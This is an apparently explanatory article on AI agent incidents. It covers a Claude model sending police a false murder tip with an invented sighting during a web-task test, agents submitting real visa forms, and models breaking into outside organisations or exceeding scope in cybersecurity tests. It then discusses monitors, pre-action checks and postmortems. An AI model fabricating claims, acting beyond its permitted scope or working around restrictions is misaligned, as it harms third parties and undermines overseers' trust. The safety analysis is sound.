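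The tip came from an automated test. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, on a police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, but the site contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

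| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing old transcripts from its cybersecurity tests | 5 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip and shuts down the test | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

From the first day, Anthropic had the test's transcript, and the police had the tip in their database and a notification email in a spam folder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the tip never reached the centre that vets such information. Nobody at either organisation had read these records, so more complete telemetry wouldn't have shortened the delay.

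Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) attributes most of the delay to the order in which Anthropic reviewed its transcripts. Anthropic started with cybersecurity tests and left supposedly lower-risk ones, such as the random-website test, until last. That order made sense for a backlog, but it meant that a test acting on live websites was not reviewed quickly.

The delay may have had other consequences. Novaknown, citing other news outlets, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, 19 of them in August. The government processed none of them. The applications may have come from a different test, but if Anthropic had read July's transcripts promptly, it would have learned that its agents were submitting forms to real organisations.

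Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police. It said it did so as soon as it finished its technical review, but it had known enough on 28 September to shut down the test. In July, it had taken about three days after identifying break-ins by its models to notify the affected organisations. A short preliminary warning would have let the police find the tip and mark it as false. No detective had acted on the tip, but Anthropic couldn't have known that without asking. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

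Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. The measure is broad, but it also prevents harmful actions on outside websites that nobody has thought to forbid. In the meantime, Anthropic can test its models on copies of websites, though a copy may not behave like the real site. The shop doesn't have this option because its agent has to deal with real customers.

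### Checking an action before it happens

Even if somebody had read the transcript the next morning, the police would already have had the tip. Only a check before the form went out could have prevented that. The two approaches have different strengths:

| | Review afterwards | Check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it can prevent | Repeats, and actions still on hold | The action itself |
| Evidence | The whole run and later outcomes | The run so far |
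| Time available | Minutes to months | Usually seconds |
| Cost of a false alarm | A reviewer's time | An interrupted task or a waiting customer |

In August 2026, Anthropic described a classifier it had built for its evaluations after the July incidents. It looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it, or unexpectedly gains internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a modified version in training, designed not to give the model an incentive to evade it.

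This classifier probably wouldn't have stopped the tip, because the test was supposed to use the internet. A check against the written instructions might also have failed, because they prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. A fixed rule against submitting any form would have stopped the tip. It would also have helped in a related test where, according to Novaknown, Anthropic had told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times Claude submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page.

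Google uses fixed checks of this kind for its operations agents. An agent that wants to divert traffic from a group of servers can't do so directly. As Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, it sends a request to a separate control system, which proceeds in stages:

1. It turns the request into a specific plan with all the details filled in.
2. It does a dry run, which predicts the effects without changing anything.
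3. It confirms that the action relates to an open incident and doesn't conflict with another action in progress.
4. It assesses the risk under current conditions. Diverting traffic may be safe at night but dangerous at the busiest hour.
5. If the risk is too high for the agent to act alone, it asks an engineer for approval.
6. After the action, it checks whether the action worked.

A dry run could have shown Lemkin how many records the agent was about to delete. The check for conflicting actions could help the shop avoid refunding an order twice when two runs each find that nobody has refunded it. But the method depends on tools that can preview their effects, so it wouldn't work for a police tip form, which has no dry-run option.

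Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often these guardrails stop a harmful action or wrongly block a good one, and Anthropic's August announcement doesn't include error rates for its classifier either. Both designs are sensible, but no one has published measurements of their benefits.

### What do these checks cost?

Every check adds delay. If a check takes two seconds and the shop applies it to all three tool calls in the run that issued the forbidden $40 refund, the run takes 15.1 seconds instead of 9.1. Checking only the refund call adds two seconds. For a coding agent that makes 500 tool calls, checking all of them would add nearly 17 minutes. Human approval takes longer. If the shop sent 5% of its refunds to a person who needed three minutes for each, the reviews would take 12.5 hours of work a day.

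False alarms also accumulate over a long run. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Code's two-stage classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of good actions. If any block ends the task and the errors are independent, a check with that error rate would wrongly end 1.2% of runs with three tool calls and 55% of runs with 200 (1 − 0.996^200).

Ending the task is therefore reasonable in a cybersecurity evaluation, where a mistaken stop wastes one test run but letting the model continue could harm an outside company. It would be a poor default for long office tasks. For those, the software could instead block the single action and stop the agent only after repeated blocks.

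When a check runs also matters. If the shop's agent cancels an order and a check then blocks the replacement, the customer is left with no order. The shop could have the software check both steps before either takes effect, or prepare a way to restore the original order.

It makes sense to check actions more strictly when they are harder to undo. The agent can look up an order without a check. The shop could hold small refunds for an hour while a monitor reads the runs, and require a person's approval for refunds above $1,000. A message that might reveal another customer's address needs a check before it goes out, because the shop can't make the address private again afterward.

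### What an agent postmortem needs

A postmortem of an ordinary outage usually covers what changed, when the service failed, how engineers responded and what they will fix. It blames nobody, so that people will describe their mistakes openly. Stopping at "the model made a mistake" is the equivalent, for an agent, of blaming an individual. Anthropic attributes most of the actions it disclosed in October to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, and is changing Claude's training. That explanation fits the false tip less well, because nothing had stopped Claude from submitting the form. The gap in the instructions and the missing check were also causes.

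Investigators of an agent incident also need evidence that a service postmortem can often do without:

| Evidence | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and its settings | A newer version may not repeat the behaviour |
| Everything the model received, including tool results and saved notes | One sentence can change what the agent does |
| The agent's permissions and the checks in force | They show what could have stopped the action |
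| An outside record of the effects | The agent's own report may be wrong |
| Repeated reruns | The same input can lead to different actions |

A test by the UK AI Security Institute shows why one rerun isn't enough to rule out a problem. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, an investigator who reran such a test once would have a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need 13 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

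The team also needs reruns to test a fix. If the failure rate were still 21%, ten reruns would all come out clean by chance about 10% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 clean reruns. It should run them in a sealed copy with simulated tools, because repeating the Philadelphia test on the live site could send the police more false tips.

Rerunning an agent with one detail changed can test an explanation for its behaviour. In the cybersecurity incidents from July's disclosure, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and they might have acted as they did because they believed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes editing a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real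 harm. This is good evidence that the false belief doesn't fully explain the behaviour, though a single transcript can't show how often the same would be true in other cases. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on the analysis.

A postmortem should also look for similar cases. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day it found possible break-ins in a July review, but that review missed a set of transcripts. The company discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

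Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The January incident had gone undetected for about seven months, and Anthropic found it because preparing for an outside review led it to recheck which transcripts it had searched.
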